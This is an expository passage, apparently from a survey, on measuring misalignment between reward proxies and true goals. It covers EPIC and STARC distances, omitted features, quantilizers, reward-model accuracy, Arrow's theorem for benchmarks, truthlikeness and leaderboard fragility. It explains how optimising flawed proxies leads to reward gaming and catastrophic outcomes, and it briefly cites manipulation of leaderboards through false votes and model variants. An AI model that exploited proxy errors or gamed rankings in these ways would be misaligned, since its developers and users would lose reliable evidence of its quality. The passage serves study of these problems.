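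where *U* is a constant. There is also a smaller constant, *L*, such that some change of this kind lowers the true return by at least *L* times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low regret in the worst case. Dividing by the range of possible returns also makes the result easier to interpret than EPIC's. Losing 0.9 of a possible 1 is serious even if the individual rewards run into the thousands.

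Both results assume finitely many states and actions and a fixed environment. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because regret is always zero where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by including the environment in the calculation, but a distance calculated for one environment then gives no guarantee about another. EPIC leaves the environment out of the calculation, which suits developers who don't know where people will use the system.

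The constants also limit which proxies STARC can rank. We can be certain that one proxy has less worst-case regret than another only if its distance is less than *L* ÷ *U* times the other's. In the example with values of 8 and 2, a STARC-style distance of 0.18 corresponds to losing the whole range, so *U* must be at least 5.6. With 10,000 actions in the same proportions, the same error gives a distance of 0.018, so *U* must be at least about 55.

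Skalse and colleagues prove that any two distances with both kinds of bound agree up to constant factors. Two such distances can still rank the same proxies in opposite orders, although they call their answer essentially complete. For example, if one distance is always between half and twice the other, two proxies at 0.2 and 0.3 on the first could be at 0.4 and 0.15 on the second.

They also tested how well the distances track regret, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. These figures support using either distance for typical errors, though random rewards probably contain few traps like Mirage. The correlation also depended on how size and distance were measured, and one change lowered it to 0.052 for the EPIC version.

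### Features missing from the proxy

A reward function may be accurate about everything it includes and still leave something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give the example of a recommendation system that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

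Suppose the two features in the proxy, revenue and engagement, start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4, for a true value of 18.8. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the proxy score rises throughout. The true value first rises to 20, when all four features are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at 0.

In this example the loss stops there, because pushing a feature below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be unlimited under the following conditions:

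- More of any feature is better, but also uses more of a limited resource.
- Changing the features far enough in any direction makes the result either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough.
- The system pursues an unchanging proxy to its limit.

Optimizing any proxy that omits a feature will then eventually push the true value below any given level, even if the proxy captures the other features perfectly. Diminishing returns are one reason the second condition might hold.

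Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid this problem. If the system leaves the omitted features unchanged, every gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain, but it is hard to protect features that nobody has listed. People can also keep updating the proxy to cover the features they currently care about most. This guarantees progress up to a point if the system moves slowly between updates and sacrifices an omitted feature only to gain on a listed one. Without that last assumption, the plan with the best worst case is to switch the system off at once.

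In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report the philosopher Neth's 2026 objection that a proxy can mention every feature and simply be too crude. They study such proxies and find conditions under which some are still catastrophic. In another of their models, there are finitely many states, and people give each one a value between 0 and 1, with none at 1. A proxy that gets only one of these values wrong can then be catastrophic. For example, a railway controller might value three of four switch settings correctly but give the fourth, which makes two trains crash, a value of 1.0, higher than the best setting's 0.9.

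This theorem shows that such a proxy exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. If the error fell on a random setting and gave it a random value between 0 and 1, the crash would have the highest value only 2.5% of the time. But with millions of settings, such an error has many more opportunities to occur.

### How hard the system optimises

The damage also depends on how strongly the system pursues high scores. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top share of the options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the example where 49 actions are worth 8 and 49 are worth 2, Q's error has the following effect.

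| Choose at random from | Average true value |
|---|---|
| all 100 actions | 5.0 |
| the 50 with the highest scores | 7.9 |
| the 10 with the highest scores | 7.4 |
| the 2 with the highest scores | 5.0 |
| the 1 with the highest score | 0 |

Q is a useful guide until the system relies on it too much. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows more generally that a sufficiently capable system that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy conveys an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A system with limited capabilities, however, can achieve gains with a much simpler proxy.

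*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of optimising a proxy depends on how common very large errors are. If they are common enough, the highest scores mostly reflect error, and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. Two proxies with the same average error can differ greatly in their largest errors, so the average is not enough to predict whether this will happen.

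### Reward models for language models

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people will prefer. They usually evaluate it by ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which it scores the preferred response above the alternatives.

Accuracy of this kind does not necessarily predict regret. In the example with values of 8 and 2, 2,598 pairs of actions have different true values. Q orders 96% of them correctly and has a regret of 10. A proxy that swapped all the 8s and 2s but scored the best action correctly would order only 8% of them correctly and have no regret.

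A chatbot's training does not jump straight to the highest-scoring response, so its starting point also matters. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the usual training method, which makes responses more likely if they score above the current average. In the simplest version of their model, each response has an internal score that changes at a rate of

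probability of the response × (its reward − average reward).

Suppose a model gives a bad response (reward 0) half the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and the best one (1) 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.304. The mediocre response gains probability at a rate of 0.145 and the best at only 0.007, so training mainly makes the mediocre response more likely. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, only the best response gains probability. Ranking accuracy on the three pairs of responses falls from 100% to 67%, but the mistake can help the model reach the best response sooner.

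Shang and colleagues prove that a reward error can be harmful, harmless or helpful. An error on a response that the model almost never gives has little effect during a limited period of training. This guarantee weakens exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one. The result is consistent with the catastrophic proxies of Cross and colleagues, which assume unlimited optimisation.

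The proofs cover a single prompt and a simplified model, but the researchers also ran experiments with language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They modified ranking accuracy to weight each mistake by the harm it was expected to do during training. The new measures usually correlated better than plain accuracy with how well the language models performed after training, but the correlation was still weak in some cases. A reward model's accuracy is therefore limited evidence of how well the resulting chatbot will perform, particularly if the comparison ignores which language model the reward model will train.

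### Rare cases and better imitation

Average accuracy can also hide rare failures in systems that learn by imitation. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes two self-driving models that learn to predict what human drivers do. Model A predicts ordinary driving better, but Model B handles rare hazards better.

Suppose hazards make up one scene in 10,000. Model A predicts ordinary driving as well as possible but gives a 50% chance of hitting each hazard, which makes its log score 0.69 worse than the best possible in those scenes. Model B scores 0.01 worse than the best possible in every scene. On average, A scores 0.00007 worse than the best possible and B scores 0.01 worse, so A is the better imitator. In a million scenes, though, A would hit about 50 of the 100 hazards and B about one. B would rank first only if hazards made up more than about 1.4% of the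 test, so the ranking again depends on how the test weights its inputs.

Even perfect imitation of human drivers may be the wrong target. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that many people roll slowly past stop signs, although the law requires a full stop.

They propose to give each requirement its own test cases and its own pass mark, so that smoother driving cannot make up for hitting pedestrians. Developers would then test the system on new requirements drawn at random, to find out whether it had learned more than the ones used in training. This could take a lot of work, since their simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements to estimate the difference between old and new requirements to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of requirement that someone thought to include.

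Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, likewise argues that systems with equal predictive performance can differ sharply in rare cases. The paper recommends simulating the systems' decisions and measuring the worst outcomes separately. For example, a system that always loses 1 has the same average loss as a system that loses 100 once in 100 decisions and nothing otherwise, but in the worst 1% of decisions the first loses 1 and the second loses 100. Simulation can reveal this difference only if the simulated conditions include the rare case.

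A system can match its target exactly in every observed situation and still fail when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a medical example with two treatments. A system correctly predicts that the first works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. In these patients, the first treatment works 20% of the time and the second 80%. But the system may have learned a different account of the disease, which predicts 80% for the first treatment and 40% for the second. No measurement on the original patients could have revealed the error, because both accounts fit the earlier data equally well. The system would then choose the first treatment, which works 60 percentage points less often than the second.

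### When distance is a sound guide

A small distance guarantees a good outcome if it limits the largest error over everything the system could choose. Random testing can rarely establish such a limit. If one input in a million has a disastrous error, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Developers are more likely to find such errors if they train a system to exploit the proxy and inspect its choices.

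An average distance can be a sound guide if four conditions hold:

- The measure ignores differences that cannot change a decision.
- The test covers the situations that the system will reach after training, in the environment where people will use it.
- The system does not optimise so strongly that it seeks out the proxy's errors.
- The target includes every feature that matters, and serious failures have limits of their own.

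Even then, as with the bounds for single prompts, we can be sure which of two systems is better only if their ranges of possible regret do not overlap.

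## Ranking systems that fail in different ways

A developer who has measured several systems on honesty, safety and helpfulness, and trusts every measurement, may still be unable to tell which is closest to its target overall. The comparison is easy when one system dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. No choice of weights can then put the dominated system ahead. Comparing systems by inclusion of their competence sets is a test for dominance that treats each input as a separate respect.

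Dominance settles few comparisons when there are many respects. If two systems' results on each respect are independent and never tie, the chance that one of them dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ for *k* respects. This is 25% for three respects, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Discarding dominated systems also shortens a list less as respects are added. Of ten such systems, on average about three remain with two respects, five with three and eight with five. Strong models tend to be strong at many things, so dominance is more common in practice than in these calculations, but it mostly separates systems of clearly different quality.

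### A majority that goes in a circle

Suppose three systems, X, Y and Z, rank as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | X | Y | Z |
| Safety | Y | Z | X |
| Helpfulness | Z | X | Y |

None of the three dominates another. We could instead prefer whichever system is better on most criteria. X beats Y (on honesty and helpfulness), Y beats Z (on honesty and safety), and Z beats X (on safety and helpfulness). The comparisons go in a circle, so no system is best.

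Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. If a developer compares two of these systems and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the order of the comparisons determines the result. Starting with X and Y makes Z the final winner, while starting with Y and Z makes X the final winner.

Three criteria can rank three systems in 216 ways, and 12 of these (about 6%) produce a circle. Circles become more likely as the number of systems grows.

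### Arrow's theorem for criteria

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every way of combining rankings has some defect of this kind. He was writing about voters and candidates. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to tests of AI models, with tasks in place of voters and models in place of candidates. If there are at least two criteria and at least three systems, no rule for combining the rankings meets all of these conditions:

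- The rule works for every possible set of rankings.
- It produces a consistent overall ranking of every pair, with ties allowed.
- If one system is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall (unanimity).
- The overall order of two systems depends only on how each criterion orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single criterion always decides the overall order, whatever the others show (non-dictatorship).

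With two criteria, the proof needs little more than the honesty and safety rankings in the table, which order X and Y differently. Suppose the rule ranks X above Y or level with it. Y is better than Z on both criteria, so the rule must rank Y above Z, and therefore X above Z. But X is better than Z only on honesty. By independence, the rule must then rank X above Z whenever X is more honest and Z is safer, regardless of how Y compares with them. Similar sets of rankings extend this result to every other pair, so honesty settles every disagreement, which makes it a dictator. If the rule ranks Y above X instead, the same reasoning makes safety the dictator.

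Each condition can be given up, at a cost.

| Condition given up | A rule this allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Works for every set of rankings | Majority comparison, where circles cannot occur | Someone has to show that they cannot |
| Ranks every pair | Dominance | Many pairs stay unranked |
| Unanimity | A fixed order that ignores the results | The ranking is useless |
| Independence | Average rank or win rate | A third system can reorder the other two |
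| Non-dictatorship | Safety first, other criteria only to break ties | A tiny gain in safety outweighs any other loss |

Circles cannot occur, for example, if the systems lie on a line from cautious to bold and each criterion has a best point on that line, with results getting worse in both directions from it. This assumes an odd number of criteria and no ties. The middle one of any three systems is then never the worst of the three on any criterion. In the table above, X, Y and Z are each worst on one criterion, so they cannot be placed on such a line.

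Zhang and Hardt give an example of what happens without independence. They rank models by win rate, the share of its comparisons with other models that a model wins. Three models are tested on nine tasks. The order is 1, 2, 3 on four tasks, 2, 3, 1 on three tasks and 3, 1, 2 on two tasks. Models 1 and 2 each win 10 comparisons and Model 3 wins 7. A fourth model is then added. Model 2 beats it on all nine tasks and Model 1 beats it on six, so Model 2 now leads Model 1 by 19 wins to 16 (the paper prints 17, but its rankings give 16). If the fourth model had instead ranked directly below Model 1 on every task, Model 1 would have led by 19 to 13. In both cases, the original three models keep the same order on every task.

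The theorem also affects accounts of similarity. The philosopher David Lewis held that the overall similarity of two possible worlds is a function of their similarity in different respects. *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* (2013) objects that rankings in each respect are not enough to determine overall similarity, and that Lewis would also need assumptions about how to measure similarity in each respect.

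### Combining content with likeness

Philosophers who study truthlikeness try to combine two criteria: how much an answer says and how closely it resembles the truth. In *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude*, Zwart and Franssen (2007) define each criterion as an order. One answer has at least as much content as a second if the second leaves open every wrong state that the first does. For likeness, they essentially use Hilpinen's order, which compares the answers' best and worst open states.

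In the weather example, where it is hot, rainy and windy, three answers reproduce the first two rows of the table above.

| Answer | States it leaves open | Errors in each |
|---|---|---|
| X | cold, dry, still | 3 |
| Y | hot, rainy, windy; cold, rainy, windy; cold, dry, still | 0, 1, 3 |
| Z | cold, rainy, windy; cold, rainy, still; cold, dry, still | 1, 2, 3 |

Ranking the answers by content gives the order X, Y, Z, because Y allows a wrong state that X rules out, and Z allows one that Y rules out. Ranking them by likeness gives Y, Z, X, because all three have the same worst state, but the best state has 0 errors for Y, 1 for Z and 3 for X.

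Zwart and Franssen prove that any rule for combining the two orders that satisfies unanimity and independence must always follow content or always follow likeness. The rule may use only the answers' positions in the two orders and must rank every pair. Arrow's theorem does not directly imply this result, because some combinations of orders never occur. For example, no three answers have the content order X, Y, Z and the likeness order Z, X, Y. Zwart and Franssen therefore check the 27 ways of settling the possible disagreements and find that each is either contradictory or always follows one of the two orders.

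They discuss three responses. The first is to keep one criterion and abandon the other, which gives up part of what people mean by closeness to the truth. The second is to let the context decide which criterion takes priority, so that no ranking holds in every context. The third is to rank by one criterion and use the other only for pairs that the first leaves unranked. Zwart earlier proposed ranking by content first, while Burger and Heidema start with likeness.

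The remaining response is to measure closeness numerically. Suppose a classroom holds 21 students, all female. One person claims that it holds 20, all male, and another that it holds 19, all female. The first claim is closer on the number, but many people would judge the second closer overall. A numerical measure can rank the second closer by giving sex enough weight. Niiniluoto's min-sum average adds a weighted likeness term to a weighted content term, and the weights determine which term prevails when the two conflict. The measure always satisfies unanimity, but someone has to choose the weights.

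The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* objects that Zwart and Franssen define the content and likeness criteria too narrowly. Their definition of content excludes Popper's original proposal, and their definition of likeness excludes Tichý's average distance, although these are the best-known examples of each approach.

### What Oddie's result rules out

Oddie avoids this objection in his 2013 paper by using broader definitions. His content requirement is Popper's principle that a stronger truth is always closer to the whole truth. His strong likeness requirement has three parts:

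- If all of an answer's open states are at the same distance from the truth, the answer is at that distance too.
- Replacing an open state with one at least as close never moves the answer further away.
- The effect of a replacement depends only on the distances of the two states and on how many states are open.

Only the average distance, whether or not the states are weighted, meets all three conditions, and adding the content requirement to those conditions makes every false answer worthless.

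A tautology leaves every state open. Ruling out one wrong state gives a stronger truth, so the average distance from the truth has to fall. Removing a number from a list lowers the average only if that number is above the average, so every wrong state must be further from the truth than the tautology is. A false answer leaves only wrong states open, so it is also further from the truth than the tautology, and no false answer can rank above saying nothing.

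Hamming distance avoids this result by violating the content requirement. In the weather example, the tautology's average distance is 1.5, and ruling out a state with one error raises the average to 11/7, or about 1.57. Meeting the requirement would mean changing the distances until system A, with its single error, ranked below a system that gave no forecast. The trivial distance, which puts all wrong states equally far from the truth, does this. The requirements are therefore consistent, but only for measures that cannot rank a false answer above an empty one.

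Anyone who wants to rank false answers has to give up one of the requirements. Without the content requirement, ruling out more errors can make a true answer rank worse. Niiniluoto's min-sum average keeps that requirement but violates the first likeness condition. If the weather is hot and rainy, the measure puts "either hot and dry or cold and rainy" further from the truth than either alternative, although each alternative contains one error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first two likeness conditions compelling, and keeping both means giving up either the third or the content requirement. Without the third, the effect of replacing one possibility in an answer can depend on which others the answer leaves open.

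### Using scores instead of rankings

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of the systems on each criterion. If we also know that X is much more honest than Y but only slightly less safe, we can use the sizes of these differences. A weighted sum of scores satisfies unanimity, has no dictator, and compares two systems without considering a third. But it requires comparable scales, so that a gain of 0.1 in honesty is worth a definite amount of safety.

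The scores below fit the circular rankings. In each of the last three columns, one criterion has half the weight and the other two have a quarter each.

| | Honesty | Safety | Helpfulness | Equal weights | Half on honesty | Half on safety | Half on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.725 | 0.625 | 0.650 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.575 |
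| Z | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.725 |

The systems tie under equal weights, and each leads under one of the other weightings. Nothing about the systems differs between the columns.

Weighting criteria implies how much of one people should be willing to give up for another. If honesty gets half the weight and safety a quarter, then 0.1 of honesty is worth 0.2 of safety. Evidence can support these weights, for example if dishonest answers cause twice as much harm as unsafe ones for the same drop in score. Equal weights need evidence too, because they imply that equal changes in score matter equally on every criterion.

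The scale of each score also acts as a weight. If a new test of helpfulness halved the gaps between systems without changing their order, Y would lead under equal weights. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would avoid this problem, since changing the units of one criterion would then multiply every system's result by the same factor. X would lead with 0.270, ahead of Z with 0.252 and Y with 0.216. But multiplication requires ratio scales, and a system that scored zero on one criterion would score zero overall. Multiplication also gives each criterion the same exponent, which is another choice of weights.

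### How little it takes to change a leaderboard

Zhang and Hardt measured the effect of such choices on 18 benchmarks that combine several tasks. Seven averaged the models' scores and eleven used win rates. For each benchmark, they calculated how much the models' rankings differed between tasks, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for unrelated ones. They then searched for irrelevant changes that would reorder the models as much as possible.

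For the benchmarks that average scores, the change replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the expected gaps between models on that task but keeps their order, so it in effect gives the task less weight. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks that mostly agreed (a disagreement score of 0.13), the most damaging combination of changes reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. On OpenLLM, whose tasks disagreed much more (0.82), it reversed 54%.

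These figures are worst cases, since the search could randomise 99% or more of a task's answers, which nearly removes the task. But even when every task kept at least half of its correct answers, randomising the rest could still reverse the order of 13% of model pairs on OpenLLM and move one model by 45% of the length of the list.

For the benchmarks that use win rates, the change was to add weaker models to a list of the top fifth. On more than half of these benchmarks, this could move a top model by at least half the length of the list. Such a move can be smaller than it sounds, because seven of the eleven benchmarks had only 26 models. Their top fifth was about five models, so half the list was a move of two places.

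Benchmarks with more disagreement between tasks were generally more sensitive to irrelevant changes. This relationship is partly arithmetic. If every task ranks the models in the same order, the better model in each pair scores higher on every task, and no weights can reverse their order. But in that case, additional tasks add little to the first. Including varied tasks gives a broader picture but makes the ranking depend more on the weights.

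A leaderboard can also depend on very few observations. Chatbot Arena asks visitors to compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each system a score *θ*. The probability that system *i* beats system *j* is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*)).

Two systems with equal scores each have a 50% chance of beating the other, and a system that leads by 3 has a chance of about 95%. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two systems, removed the votes with the largest effects, and recalculated the scores to confirm the change. The table shows results for votes by people.

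| Leaderboard | Votes | Removals enough to change the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 |

In the two votes on Chatbot Arena, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it moved ahead of another version of GPT-4. Surprising results like these have the most influence because the formula adjusts scores in proportion to the gap between the result and the predicted probability. A defeat counts for 0.95 if the system had a 95% chance of winning, but only 0.5 if the systems were evenly matched.

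Huang and colleagues chose the two votes whose removal would most affect the lead, and removing two at random would almost certainly have had less effect. The result shows that the top two systems were nearly tied, so the leaderboard was poor evidence that one was better than the other. The result gives no reason to doubt that either was better than the models in 43rd and 45th place. MT-bench is more stable, perhaps because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions, though it also compares only six models. Replacing people with AI judges made Chatbot Arena's leader slightly harder to change (9 verdicts out of 49,938) and MT-bench's easier (40 out of 2,400).

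Deliberate manipulation can have similar effects. Huang and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2025), who found that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top rankings on Chatbot Arena. They also cite Perlitz and colleagues (2024), who showed that entering many slightly weaker variants of a model can raise its position on leaderboards that use win rates. The newcomer directly below Model 1 had this effect.

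Leaderboard operators also change their measures. Artificial Analysis, for example, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index and has revised the index several times. If a new version adds tests or changes their weights, its scores are not comparable with earlier ones, because the same model can score differently under each version. Two models with the same index score may also fail on different tests, so a user who cares most about one kind of task may have a clear reason to prefer one of them.

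The software that connects a model to a test can also change a ranking. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of puzzles with the test's standard software and 95% with software its developer designed for it, while a rival scores 70% and 90%. The rival ranks higher with the standard software but lower when each model uses its own developer's software. The standard scores are right for comparing models under equal conditions, but a customer who will use the developers' software has reason to compare the other scores.

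### Ranking only where the measures agree

A more cautious approach is to collect all the measures someone could reasonably defend, rank one system above another only if every measure does, and report the remaining pairs as unranked. The result is always a consistent partial order, because if every measure puts system A above B and B above C, every measure also puts A above C.

Unranked systems must not be treated as equal. If disagreements between honesty and safety counted as ties, X would tie with both Y and Z. That would make Y and Z equal, even though Y is better than Z on both measures. Zwart and Franssen exclude a rule of this kind for the same reason. Leaving X unranked against the other two avoids the contradiction.

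If the admissible measures are all the weighted sums with positive weights, this approach gives the same ranking as dominance. Narrowing the range of weights ranks more pairs. Suppose a fourth system, W, scores 0.85 on honesty, 0.85 on safety and 0.55 on helpfulness. It dominates none of the others. But if everyone agrees that each criterion deserves between 20% and 50% of the weight, W ranks above X and Y under all admissible weights. W and Z stay unranked because W leads by 0.75 to 0.67 under equal weights, while Z leads by 0.74 to 0.70 when helpfulness has 50% of the weight, safety 30% and honesty 20%. Using only equal weights would have put W ahead of Z without showing that the order depends on the weights.

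Only the extremes of a range of weights need checking, because the difference between two systems' weighted sums changes at a constant rate as the weights change. If one system is ahead at every extreme, it is ahead throughout the range. Here there are six extremes, one for each way of assigning 50%, 30% and 20% to the three criteria.

If both weather vocabularies are admissible, no two of A, B and C can be ranked, because switching from the usual terms to the hot–minnesotan–arizonan ones reverses their order. But a system that answers "hot, rainy and still" ranks above B, because it makes one error in each vocabulary and B makes two in each. This ranking would no longer hold if all 28 vocabularies were admissible, because for any two wrong answers, the first has fewer errors in some vocabularies and the second has fewer in others.

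Some comparisons of real systems pass a similar test. In Yang and colleagues' study of image generators, the copy trained on three kinds of features ranks above the original generator in all six feature spaces, while the Inception and SigLIP copies would stay unranked.

Leaving pairs unranked creates a risk when a developer replaces systems one at a time. With weights between 20% and 50%, W and Z are unranked, and so are Z and X. A developer who accepts any replacement that does not rank below the current system could therefore switch from W to Z and later from Z to X, even though X ranks below W. Comparing each new version with all earlier ones, not just the latest, prevents this.

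### Who decides what is admissible

Adding a measure can only remove rankings, so anyone who can propose measures can block a ranking. A company whose model ranks below another could ask for a test on which its own model leads, and the two models would become unranked. Excluding measures can create rankings, and a developer who admits just one measure gets a complete ranking that may reflect only that choice.

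People can limit both kinds of manipulation by agreeing on the measures before they see the scores, and by asking for a reason that does not mention any particular system. "Minnesotan" is inadmissible for most purposes because nobody needs to know it, but it is admissible for a farmer whose crop depends on it. For a medical chatbot, doctors can judge which errors are dangerous, while patients can better decide how much inconvenience they would accept to avoid them. If these groups still disagree about the weights, it is reasonable to admit the range between their answers.

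On many leaderboards, the weight of each topic depends on how often visitors ask about it, which may have little to do with what a hospital or a software company needs. Huang and colleagues note that the 16 largest topics on Chatbot Arena include poetry writing and film recommendations, where preferences are largely a matter of taste.

### Measuring only the order of pairs

One recent proposal avoids putting a number on how good each response is. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, starts with a reference, such as a group of people or a stronger model, that has chosen the better of two responses to each of many prompts. The measure is the probability that the tested model orders a pair in the same way:

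agreement = P(score of the preferred response > score of the rejected one).

The model's score for a response can be the average log probability it gives to the response's tokens. Agreement is 1 if the model orders every pair as the reference does, and about 0.5 if it orders them at random.

Because each pair counts as either right or wrong, Li can calculate how many independent pairs are enough for a given precision. To be within *ε* of the true agreement with probability 1 − *δ*, it is enough to have

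ln(2 ÷ *δ*) ÷ (2*ε*²)

pairs. With 95% confidence, that is 738 pairs for an error of 0.05 and 4,612 for an error of 0.02. A model that orders 720 of 1,000 pairs correctly has a true agreement between about 0.68 and 0.76. A rival with 740 correct would therefore be too close to rank on these separate intervals, although comparing the two models pair by pair might reveal a difference.

In tests on the Qwen2.5 family, agreement rose with model size and with training to follow instructions, and it varied between subsets of the reference pairs. This variation can change rankings because the measure is an average over a chosen collection of pairs. Suppose one model agrees with the reference on 80% of mathematics pairs and 60% of safety pairs, and another on 65% and 70%. The first leads by 70% to 67.5% if the collection is half mathematics and half safety, but the second leads by 68.5% to 66% if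 the collection is 30% mathematics and 70% safety. Li therefore defines agreement only relative to a particular collection of pairs.

Counting correctly ordered pairs also ignores how much better one response is than the other. A reward model can order 96% of pairs correctly and still give the highest score to the worst action. Li therefore suggests also reporting the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Estimating this average takes more data if the scores vary widely, and using it brings back the problem of scale.

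The reference's own preferences can form a cycle. Suppose that, of the three criteria honesty, safety and helpfulness, response X beats Y on two, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. A reference that follows the majority of the criteria then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A model that gives each response a single score can match at most two of these three preferences, so its agreement with the reference cannot exceed 2/3 if the pairs are equally common. Developers should therefore check a reference for cycles before they attribute low agreement to the model.
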